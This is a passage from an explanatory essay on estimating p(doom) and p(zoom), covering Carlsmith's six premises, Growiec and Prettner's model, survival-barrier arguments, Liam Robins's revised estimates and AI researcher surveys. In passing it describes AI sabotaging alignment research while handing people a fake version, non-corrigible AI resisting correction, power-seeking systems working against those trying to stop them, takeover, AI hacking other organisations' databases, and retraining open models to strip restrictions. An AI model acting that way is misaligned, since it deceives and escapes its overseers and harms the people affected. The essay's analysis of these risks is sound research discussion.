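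Much therefore depends on whether people can check a solution they could not have found. Alexander hopefully compares this to calculus, which took Newton to invent but which many students can use and confirm. A friend replied that far fewer students could spot a subtle flaw, and that it took Einstein to find the one in Newton's theory of gravity. A language such as Lean lets a computer check a mathematical proof whoever wrote it, but no comparable checker exists for the claim that a system will never turn on people. Alexander suggests beginning with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, because people could try a proposed method on many test AIs and see whether it worked.

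The length of the gap between the helpers and the killer matters just as much. If a system can jump from slightly below human level to far above it in one training run, there will be no helpers. If self-replicating nanotechnology is easy to invent, the gap will be short, and if it is impossible, there may be no single world-killing AI. Pandemics and nuclear weapons would be poor substitutes for nanotechnology if the AI still needed people to run the power stations. Alexander expected gradual progress, which gives people more time, but he acknowledged that some people think nearly everything depends on whether progress is gradual.

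Alexander would also expect people to muddle through if AIs became single-minded only at a level well above human genius, but to die if they did so well before that level. If misaligned AIs wanted different things, some might prefer a bargain with people to an alliance with each other, though Yudkowsky worries that superintelligences will be able to make binding commitments to one another that humans cannot join. If developers caught a few sleeper agents, the public might start to distrust every similar system, or companies might dismiss the cases as isolated faults. Alexander was not too optimistic about the response, although the strong reaction to the fairly mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had encouraged him a little.

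His later version on Astral Codex Ten compares the dumbest AI that can solve alignment with the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. With the current level of safety work, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so. If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would put the chance at 50%.

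He adds that sabotage might be difficult because a misaligned AI has its own alignment problem. It wants its successors to share its goals, so it has to do good alignment research while handing people a fake version. That is harder than just doing bad work, and people might catch it. But this argument applies only to AIs that care about their successors and expect to influence them. Alexander's opposing point seems stronger. Companies train AI most effectively on tasks with plenty of data and clear measures of success, and alignment may have too little of either. AI could then become extremely good at mathematics, engineering and weapons design well before it was much use for alignment.

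### Futures that are neither

A race with two finishing lines leaves out many of the futures that people expect. Aaronson and Barak describe five, without giving probabilities:

- In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out of steam, and AI ends up somewhat like nuclear power, useful but disappointing.
- In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, remains a tool, and does far more good than harm.
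- AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny elite whose orders nobody can refuse.
- In Singularia, superintelligent AIs treat people kindly and give them abundance.
- In Paperclipalypse, superintelligent AIs kill everyone, out of hostility or indifference.

Paperclipalypse is doom, and Singularia is roughly zoom, though it might fail Wang's test because its AIs act as benevolent gods. Neither event happens in the other three scenarios, although AI-Dystopia could count as doom if the definition includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. One of the post's readers noticed that some people who worry about AI want to reach Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while others want to reach Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse, which may be why they agree on so little. P(doom) and p(zoom) address only the choice between Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

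One of these worlds can also turn into another. Futurama in 2040 could become Singularia or Paperclipalypse by 2060, in which case it would have counted as "neither yet". AI-Fizzle could be permanent, which the competing-events formula can't represent because constant rates guarantee that one of the events eventually happens. If AI had a 20% chance of fizzling for good, and the worked example applied otherwise, the eventual probabilities would be 20% doom, 60% zoom and 20% neither. Governments could also deliberately try to keep the world in the "neither" state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to do this, and argues that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to take part.

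Superintelligence could lead to an outcome between wonderful and terrible. The blogger Lovre, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, graphs the standard story as a probability distribution over how much value the future might contain, with one peak near 0%, where everyone dies, and another near 100%, where alignment works and utopia follows. Lovre expects more of the probability to lie in between, for four reasons. Weaker AIs will already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any AI can permanently disempower humanity. AI may be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people may never use it for anything as ambitious as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. People may also find it easier to trade with AIs than the standard story assumes.

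This is a good argument against treating p(zoom) as the probability of utopia, but a weaker one against using p(zoom) at all, because zoom could be a clear event followed by a broad range of futures. The point about uneven abilities is a stronger objection because it makes the event itself hard to define. If one AI far surpasses mathematicians in 2027 and another far surpasses diplomats in 2045, there may be no year in which superintelligence arrived, and so no clear answer to whether doom or zoom came first.

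The philosopher MacAskill (2025) also argues in *Better Futures* that humanity could survive and still fall far short of the best possible future. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. If each of five factors reached 70% of its best level, the future would have only about 17% of the best possible value. Someone who accepts this view could have a p(zoom) of 90% and still expect humanity to miss most of what it could have achieved.

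Alexander gives much of the probability to outcomes between the extremes. He puts the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity at 20%. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence. That is 30% of the remaining 80%, or 24% overall, which leaves a 56% chance of avoiding both. For the year 2100, he gives a 40% chance of a world that seems like utopia to its inhabitants and a 20% chance of one that would also seem like utopia to people today. His p(zoom) could be almost anything up to 80%, depending on how good the result has to be. Surveys of AI researchers also put much of the probability between the extremes. In one described in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential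 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median answers were 20% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one.

Vinding (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on AI pause*, where he criticizes the habit of treating loss of control to AI as bad and continued human control as good. He is especially concerned about futures with astronomical suffering, which he thinks people could also create. He quotes Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI.

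The 52% is one person's estimate of one kind of harm, and someone who also values human lives and achievements would have plenty of other reasons to prefer human control. Extinction counts toward p(doom) whatever the AIs do afterward, but Vinding's objection does apply to the word "safe". A superintelligence that did exactly what cruel or careless people wanted could create a terrible future without killing anyone, and if "safe" means only "under human control", that future counts toward p(zoom).

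### Whether safe superintelligence ends the danger

The formula's remaining assumption is that nothing goes wrong after zoom. McAleese gives the usual argument that an aligned superintelligence would pose no existential risk itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate all other existential risks. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this confuses controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it. He sees the basic problem as the power that superintelligence provides, whether people or machines use it.

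Nielsen's argument starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be a cheap, simple, undiscovered technology that could end civilization. Nobody knows of one yet, but a possible candidate is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Superintelligence would speed up science, including the discovery of such technologies. Nielsen doubts that people could have the benefits of this research without the dangers, since quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

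Nielsen expects many groups, including armies and open-source developers, to build their own AIs and disagree about what an AI should refuse, so one aligned AI's refusal to help with a weapon might not stop another from helping. Removing an AI's restrictions may also be easy. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars someone could retrain an existing open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. There are also plenty of people with bad intentions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens, but according to one historian, police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they lacked.

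The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that society would defend itself as it has against earlier technologies, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using the police, this time with help from superintelligence. He expects this to work for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up if AI improves quickly. No general law determines how hard defence is compared with attack, so whether society could keep defending itself seems to be an open question about nature as much as about AI.

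Another possible answer is that the first safe superintelligence could stop anyone from building an unsafe one. Nielsen thinks this would require a single organization to gain totalitarian dominance. If he is right, zoom would end the risk only if the world were governed much better than it is now, or if power were concentrated to a degree that many people would count as a form of doom.

In the worked example, zoom eventually comes first in 75% of futures. If AI-enabled extinction followed in a tenth of those, the chance of extinction at some point would be 25% + 7.5%, or 32.5%. P(zoom) would still be 75%, and the two would add up to 107.5% because some futures contain both events. If any constant hazard remained after zoom, however small, extinction would be certain in the long run, so safe superintelligence has to keep pushing the hazard toward zero.

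### Why p(zoom) is not 1 − p(doom)

If p(doom) means AI-caused extinction at any time before the deadline, and p(zoom) means that safe superintelligence comes first before the same deadline, they are related as follows:

p(zoom) = 1 − p(doom) − P(neither) + P(zoom, then doom)

In the worked example, with zoom ending the risk, p(zoom) by year 20 is 100% − 14% − 45%, or 41%. Subtracting only p(doom) from 1 would give 86%, more than twice as much. This shortcut is correct only if the last two terms are equal. The simplest case is that both are zero, which requires waiting until one event or the other has happened, ruling out a permanent fizzle, and assuming that safe superintelligence never leads to extinction. Over 20 years, most of the error comes from ignoring the chance that neither event has happened.

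Doom and zoom overlap more under wider definitions of doom. For example, one person might use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. This would be both doom and zoom if doom includes permanent disempowerment and "safe" means obedient. Anyone who gives a p(zoom) should therefore use the same deadline as for p(doom), say what "safe" requires, and separately give the probability that neither happens.

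The writer Robert Wright's views show why a high chance of survival does not imply a high p(zoom). In *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, an interview about Wright's book *The God Test*, Shapira described him as giving 19 to 1 odds, or a 95% chance, that humanity will pull through. Wright also thinks that AI dystopia is likely within eight years on the present course, and that things could go worse than the Second World War without causing extinction, so his 95% is mostly a probability that people will still be here.

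## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

Carla, the hypothetical forecaster, got most of her 12% by multiplying the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 by the chance of doom if they do. Longer estimates extend the same idea. The forecaster lists the things that must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe, gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps A, B and C:

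P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This holds for any three events, whether or not they influence each other, but only if each number is conditional on the earlier steps. On most nights there is no fire engine outside a given house, but if the house is on fire and someone has called for help, there very probably is one. Using the everyday figure for the fire engine in a chain about house fires would make the result far too low, and the same mistake is much harder to spot in a chain about AI.

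### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out a chain of steps that many later writers borrow or answer. Carlsmith considered one danger, that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would achieve.

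| Carlsmith's premises | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
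| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the product most. Premise 3 can fail because alignment turns out to be manageable, and premise 5 can fail because a trillion dollars of damage would alert people while they could still respond. Carlsmith thought this response would differ from cleaning up after an ordinary accident, because a capable, power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, he points out, is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread.

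Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5% and called this estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. In a chain this long, small changes to several steps can double the product. Raising the first five numbers by at most 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%. Few people could say with confidence whether they would put premise 3 at 40% or 46%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the reviewers who put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain got different probabilities.

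His figure also covers fewer risks than many people include in p(doom). He left out terrorists using AI to make weapons, for instance, and said there were plenty of other reasons to worry about the technology. Even someone who accepted all six numbers would need a higher p(doom) by 2070 to include these other risks.

### A chain with two routes to doom

When the same disaster can happen in more than one way, the forecaster needs a separate product for each way, and has to add them up. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner do this with four probabilities:

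- p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives by the deadline, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people.
- p2 is the chance that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p3 is the chance that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p4 is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it is "non-corrigible", which here means that it fails to correct them when circumstances change or people learn something new.

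The formula is:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The first product covers an AI that is misaligned when it takes over, and the second covers one that starts aligned but goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner imagine an aligned AI whose rapid economic growth causes severe climate change. People would then want to change course, but an AI that could not revise its objective would resist.

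Takeover leads to doom unless the AI is both aligned and corrigible, so the formula is the same as p1 × p2 × [1 − (1 − p3) × (1 − p4)]. It is easy to misremember this as p1 × p2 × (1 − p3 × p4), which would be correct if p3 and p4 were the chances that things go well. The two versions agree when every input is 50%, but generally differ otherwise.

Growiec and Prettner chose sets of inputs that land near the public estimates of well-known people, and warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. Two of their rows produce almost the same p(doom). The last three columns follow from the same inputs:

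| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 11% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Someone with the first set of beliefs thinks transformative AI may never come but would be very dangerous if it did. Someone with the second is sure it is coming and fairly confident that people will stay in charge. The last column, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", is the model's closest equivalent to zoom. That outcome requires a takeover, because they think slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. A higher p2 therefore raises the chance of both the best and the worst outcomes. Someone like Wang, who rejects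 any handover to AI, would not accept their best outcome as good.

In the model, AI can cause doom only through a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. But they also treat every takeover by a misaligned AI as doom, which is reasonable only because they count permanent disempowerment as doom. If one in four takeovers led to extinction, as Redwood Research estimates, the probability of extinction would be much lower than the probability of doom.

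### Asking what would save humanity

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise round and ask how humanity might survive. These three philosophers describe four barriers between people and destruction by AI, and see a difficulty with each:

- *Technical plateau:* the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But progress has been fast, and millions of AIs at roughly human level might be dangerous even if superintelligence is impossible.
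- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research. But each country and company would gain by continuing, so nearly everyone would have to agree and keep to the agreement.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. But people and AIs would compete for resources, and people would be trying to control the AIs.
- *Oversight:* some AIs want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. But the more powerful the AI, the more reliable the detection has to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make anything.

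They compare the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is safe as long as one slice stops the danger, so p(doom) is the probability that all four fail. To calculate it, they judge each barrier on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Their analogy is a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. The second company improves the castaway's chances only if it would send a boat when the first one doesn't, since a second boat is no use to someone already rescued.

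If each barrier had an even chance of holding once the others had failed, p(doom) would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. For p(doom) to be 1%, each would need a 68% chance of holding, and for it to be 0.1%, about 82%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. Being 68% sure of one barrier on its own doesn't seem unreasonable, but that confidence is much harder to justify for oversight if the science was easy, the ban failed and the AIs turned out hostile.

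Their figures would not be comparable with Carlsmith's, because they consider the next few thousand years and count a loss of human autonomy as failing to survive. The long period makes two of the barriers look especially weak. A ban would have to outlast many governments, and an oversight system with a 99.9% chance of working each year would have only a 37% chance of working for a thousand years in a row.

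The philosophers also want to shift the burden of proof. Sceptics usually attack the story of how AI would kill everyone as speculative, but if they have to say which barrier will hold and why, their own story may turn out to be just as speculative. This is a fair demand in a debate, but it shouldn't affect the probability. The chances of doom and survival must add up to 100%, so listing what must go wrong and listing what might save people should give the same chance of doom, given the same deadline and definition. Anyone who gets 5% one way and 25% the other has contradicted themselves and can look for the step responsible.

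### A chain that gives 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five barriers of this kind in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long rebuttal, and checked with the blogger exactly what each step meant:

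| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Chance of getting past it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AIs that could seize power | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all of them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers invent better alignment methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous AIs, shut them down and ban them until alignment is solved | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
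| Advanced AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The blogger called it "totally fucking insane" that the risk was as high as 2.6%, and thought a reader was much more likely to die this way than in a car accident. That figure covers only misaligned AI, and he gave another 8% to misuse. If the two don't overlap, his total probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable is over 10%, and the chain covers about a quarter of that.

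Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods have essentially no chance of aligning a superintelligence. Setting both alignment steps in the table to zero gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 29%. That is eleven times the blogger's estimate but still far from near-certainty, because the blogger also thinks people would probably notice a dangerous AI in time and stop. A critic who considers extinction nearly certain would therefore have to disagree with the blogger about politics as well as alignment.

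Harms spends much of his reply on the second step. The blogger used "ordinary training" to mean methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people reward the answers they like. He argued that this produces a creature people like, and that existing models are nice and friendly. Harms answered that a model rewarded for pleasing people learns to tell them what they want to hear. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. Harms thinks today's models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage. In conversation, the blogger conceded that the models had been not so much nice as not agentic, meaning that they did not pursue long-term goals of their own. This weakens the blogger's evidence for 70%, because the chain concerns AIs that do pursue such goals.

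### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins published a p(doom) of 2.76% in June 2025. Fourteen months later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gave a figure more than six times as high. He published the steps both times, so readers can see what changed. Most of the rise did not come from the steps.

Robins used the "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims that Shapira, the podcast host, compiled. Anyone who doesn't expect doom has to accept at least one of them, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that an unaligned superintelligence would spare people. Robins gave nearly every claim a probability, merged two that he thought were the same, and left out the last, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

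His 2026 totals fit a calculation with two routes. Along the first, superintelligence arrives, it is a physical threat, its intelligence does not make it good, it tries to conquer the universe, alignment fails, people fail to stop it and it does not spare them:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 32.9%

The second route starts from the 46.6% of futures in which superintelligence arrives without becoming an unaligned threat. Robins gives these a 20% chance of going badly anyway, which adds 9.3 points and brings the total to 42.2%. He calls this his "inside view", meaning what his own model implies before he considers other people's opinions.

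The same calculation for 2025 gives 37.5%. Three steps moved in between:

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on the 37.5% of changing only this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | +4.4 points |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +4.4 points |
| People would identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | −3.5 points |

Robins lowered the first because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics. He lowered the second partly because increasingly intelligent systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases, though he called this evidence fairly weak. The third change was good news. There had been several alarming but limited incidents, and laboratories and governments had reacted. People working on AI safety had long feared that AI would instead go from harmless to lethal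 in one jump.

The rest of the rise comes from how he treated other people's opinions. In 2025 he multiplied his inside view by 0.75 because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. These factors multiply to 0.09, so he would have reported 9% even if his chain had given a 100% chance of doom.

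He called the three numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. Applied properly, they would have reduced 37.5% to about 5%. His method reduced it to 3.38%, the figure he has used since revising the post later that June. The original 2.76% came from the same discounts, but its chain gave AI a 50% chance of trying to conquer the universe instead of 75%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira soon persuaded him during a debate to raise his estimate from 3% to 8%, and argued that this was a bigger change than it sounded because the odds against doom had fallen from about 32 to 1 to under 12 to 1.

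By 2026 Robins thought that two of the three discounts were mistakes. Most past prophecies of doom came from cranks and zealots, not from leading experts in the technology concerned, and nobody could have lived to record a prophecy of extinction that came true. Developers and officials had either begun to warn of the danger or, in his view, had reasons other than safety for staying quiet. He kept only the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave them 60% of the weight:

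0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new chain would have given 3.8% with the old discounts, and the old chain would have given 15.5% with the new weighting. Robins says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives about 5%. His title states the estimate to two decimal places, even though this defensible change of method alters it by a factor of more than three.

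### How chains go wrong

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for making almost any event look unlikely by breaking it into many stages and giving each a modest probability. Yudkowsky lists three errors. People do not update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same end. They also prefer probabilities near the middle, so multiplying enough of them gives a result close to zero.

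The blogger knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier barriers had failed. He contrasted his chain with an argument by Nate Silver, who had broken Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Trump was very likely to pass the later stages once he had passed the first few. The blogger thought AI was different, because researchers might still align it even if training went wrong and there had been no warnings.

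His two alignment steps show how difficult this is to get right. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and better methods a 70% chance if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case both approaches work, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has an independent 40% chance of working. Each approach then has a 70% chance overall. But if ordinary training fails, alignment must be hard, so better methods have only a 40% chance of working. Both approaches therefore fail in 18% of futures (0.3 × 0.6) instead of 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and the final answer doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%.

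The blogger may have a good reason for using 70% twice, since better methods could be so different from ordinary training that the failure of one is little evidence about the other. But he also wrote that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty, and Harms objects to applying this sort of general caution deep inside a chain. His example is surviving superintelligence for a hundred years, which requires surviving each year. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable for that year, and for all the others. Multiplying those hundred probabilities gives about a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years. The resulting 63% chance of doom comes from the number of steps, not from any knowledge about AI.

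Splitting a story into more steps tends to lower p(doom) if the steps are things that must go wrong, and to raise it if they are things that must go right. Survival stories have the same problem, because p(doom) is the product of the barriers' failure probabilities, and every barrier that someone adds makes it smaller. With five barriers that each fail 80% of the time, p(doom) is about 33%, and with ten it is about 11%. A new barrier should lower the estimate only if it could save humanity when all the earlier ones have failed.

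Missing routes always make the result too low. Harms mentions several that the 2.6% leaves out. Someone might misuse an obedient superintelligence, as the blogger agrees. One hostile AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. People might gradually lose their power to AIs that outcompete them, without any AI deciding to seize it. There may also be routes nobody has thought of. A chain that stopped at alignment would also miss Robins's second route, futures that go badly even though superintelligence never becomes an unaligned threat, which accounts for over a fifth of his inside view.

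People can also make the opposite mistake. Bentham's Bulldog points to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story convincing and forget that each extra detail makes it less likely. *The basic case for doom* describes the argument as needing only a few steps, none of them obviously wrong. That is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't justify a high probability of doom, since five steps that are each 70% likely, given the ones before, have only a 17% chance of all being true.

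Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people should enter a range of possible values for each step instead of a single number, and that doing so moves them towards the lower end of what they already believed. For example, suppose a chain has two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. Multiplying the averages, 50% for each step, gives a risk of 25%. Using both possible values for each step gives a one in four chance that the risk is 1%, an even chance that it is 9%, and a one in four chance that it is 81%. The median is therefore 9%, well below 25%.

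However, the average over those cases is still 25%, and a betting probability should reflect the average. The middle value only describes how dangerous the world most likely is. Bates's practical advice still holds. He recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is one of the dangerous ones, which is very valuable if most of the risk comes from that possibility.

### Why people use chains anyway

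Someone who rejects chains and estimates a 1% chance of doom directly still has beliefs about the steps. If they give 90% to people building powerful AI, 90% to there being strong reasons to deploy it, and 95% to permanent disempowerment being a catastrophe, then Carlsmith's other three premises must multiply to about 1.3%, an average of roughly 24% each. A critic can ask which of the three they find so unlikely, and why. The same check applies to pessimists, who need an average of more than 99% per step to reach 95% through six necessary steps, unless there are other routes to doom.

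Carlsmith sympathises with people who refuse to forecast at all, but thinks that anyone who cares about the future and tries to influence it is already betting on it, with or without a number. He hoped his chain of steps would make debate more productive, and didn't want to push readers towards a specific figure. For ordinary readers, the main benefit may be confidence. The 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* took listeners through one such estimate, and the most common comment afterwards was that it had made people feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others.

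The probabilities in a chain can only be as good as the arguments behind each step, and one can work on those arguments without multiplying any probabilities. Gowers, the mathematician who restricts "x-risk" to extinction, takes this approach. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, and had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He began reading seriously in 2026, after agreeing to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety.

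Gowers sorts the debate into layers. At the bottom are the objections people raise when they first hear about the risk, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, for example, he told Yudkowsky in an unreleased three-hour recorded conversation that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

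Carlsmith's chain requires only that a system make plans in pursuit of objectives, and Growiec and Prettner say explicitly that an AI needs neither consciousness nor hostility to take over. Anyone who assigns a low probability to dangerous AI goals therefore has to explain why systems that plan would not plan to gain power. Bentham's Bulldog tries to do this by arguing that training will give them goals people like, and Harms's point about slaveholders is a higher-level reply.

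Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected. He writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons learn the replies and answer them. He joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be, and because, with so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think about the risk.

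## Asking AI researchers: surveys and what they show

Someone who cannot judge every step of a chain might ask the people who build AI what they think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of this kind, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. Their answers are now three years old and show what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

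Respondents received one of three extinction questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the deadline varied. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also give the share of people who answered 10% or more:

| Question | Cause and deadline | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
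|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

All of these probabilities cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She suspects it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote in other disasters they had in mind.

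### How the mean can be 14.4% and the median 5%

Suppose nine researchers answer the 100-year question with 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 14.4%. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 18.9% but the median would stay at 5%. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so researchers who think the risk is tiny can't lower the mean nearly as much as worried researchers can raise it.

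The real answers are similarly lopsided. Their standard deviation is 22.2 percentage points, which is larger than the mean, and the middle half of them span 19.9 points. Since the median is 5%, the upper quartile must lie between 19.9% and 24.9%. It was probably 20%, because people tend to give round numbers. If so, the lower quartile was 0.1%, meaning about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 20% or more and another quarter put it at 0.1% or less.

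The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle. The mean is what someone would get, on average, by adopting a randomly chosen respondent's answer. Reporting either number as "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" or "14%" is misleading, because it implies agreement among researchers whose answers differ by a factor of hundreds.

### The question closest to p(zoom)

Nearly everyone also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that it would exist at some point, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results from 2,704 people:

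| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing much more | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% because each person's answers had to. The medians add up to only 75% because the person with the median answer on one row may not have the median answer on another.

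"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" comes closer to measuring p(zoom) than any other large survey of researchers, because it asked the same people about both the best and worst outcomes. Many took both seriously. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

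But the 23% isn't a p(zoom), because it assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives. An unconditional figure would also need to account for the chance that it does. High-level machine intelligence also isn't necessarily superintelligence. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% that it would be within thirty years.

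The larger problem is that the question is about how good the future will be, not which event comes first. A world like Futurama, where AI stays a useful tool, might count as extremely good without a superintelligence, while a safe superintelligence whose owners kept most of the benefits might count only as good overall. The respondents' p(zoom) could therefore be higher or lower than 23%. They put 68% of the probability between the two extremes, so comparing only the extremes, 23% to 9%, to get a 72% chance of zoom ignores most of their forecast.

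The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in the 2016 survey to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three surveys.

### Newer surveys

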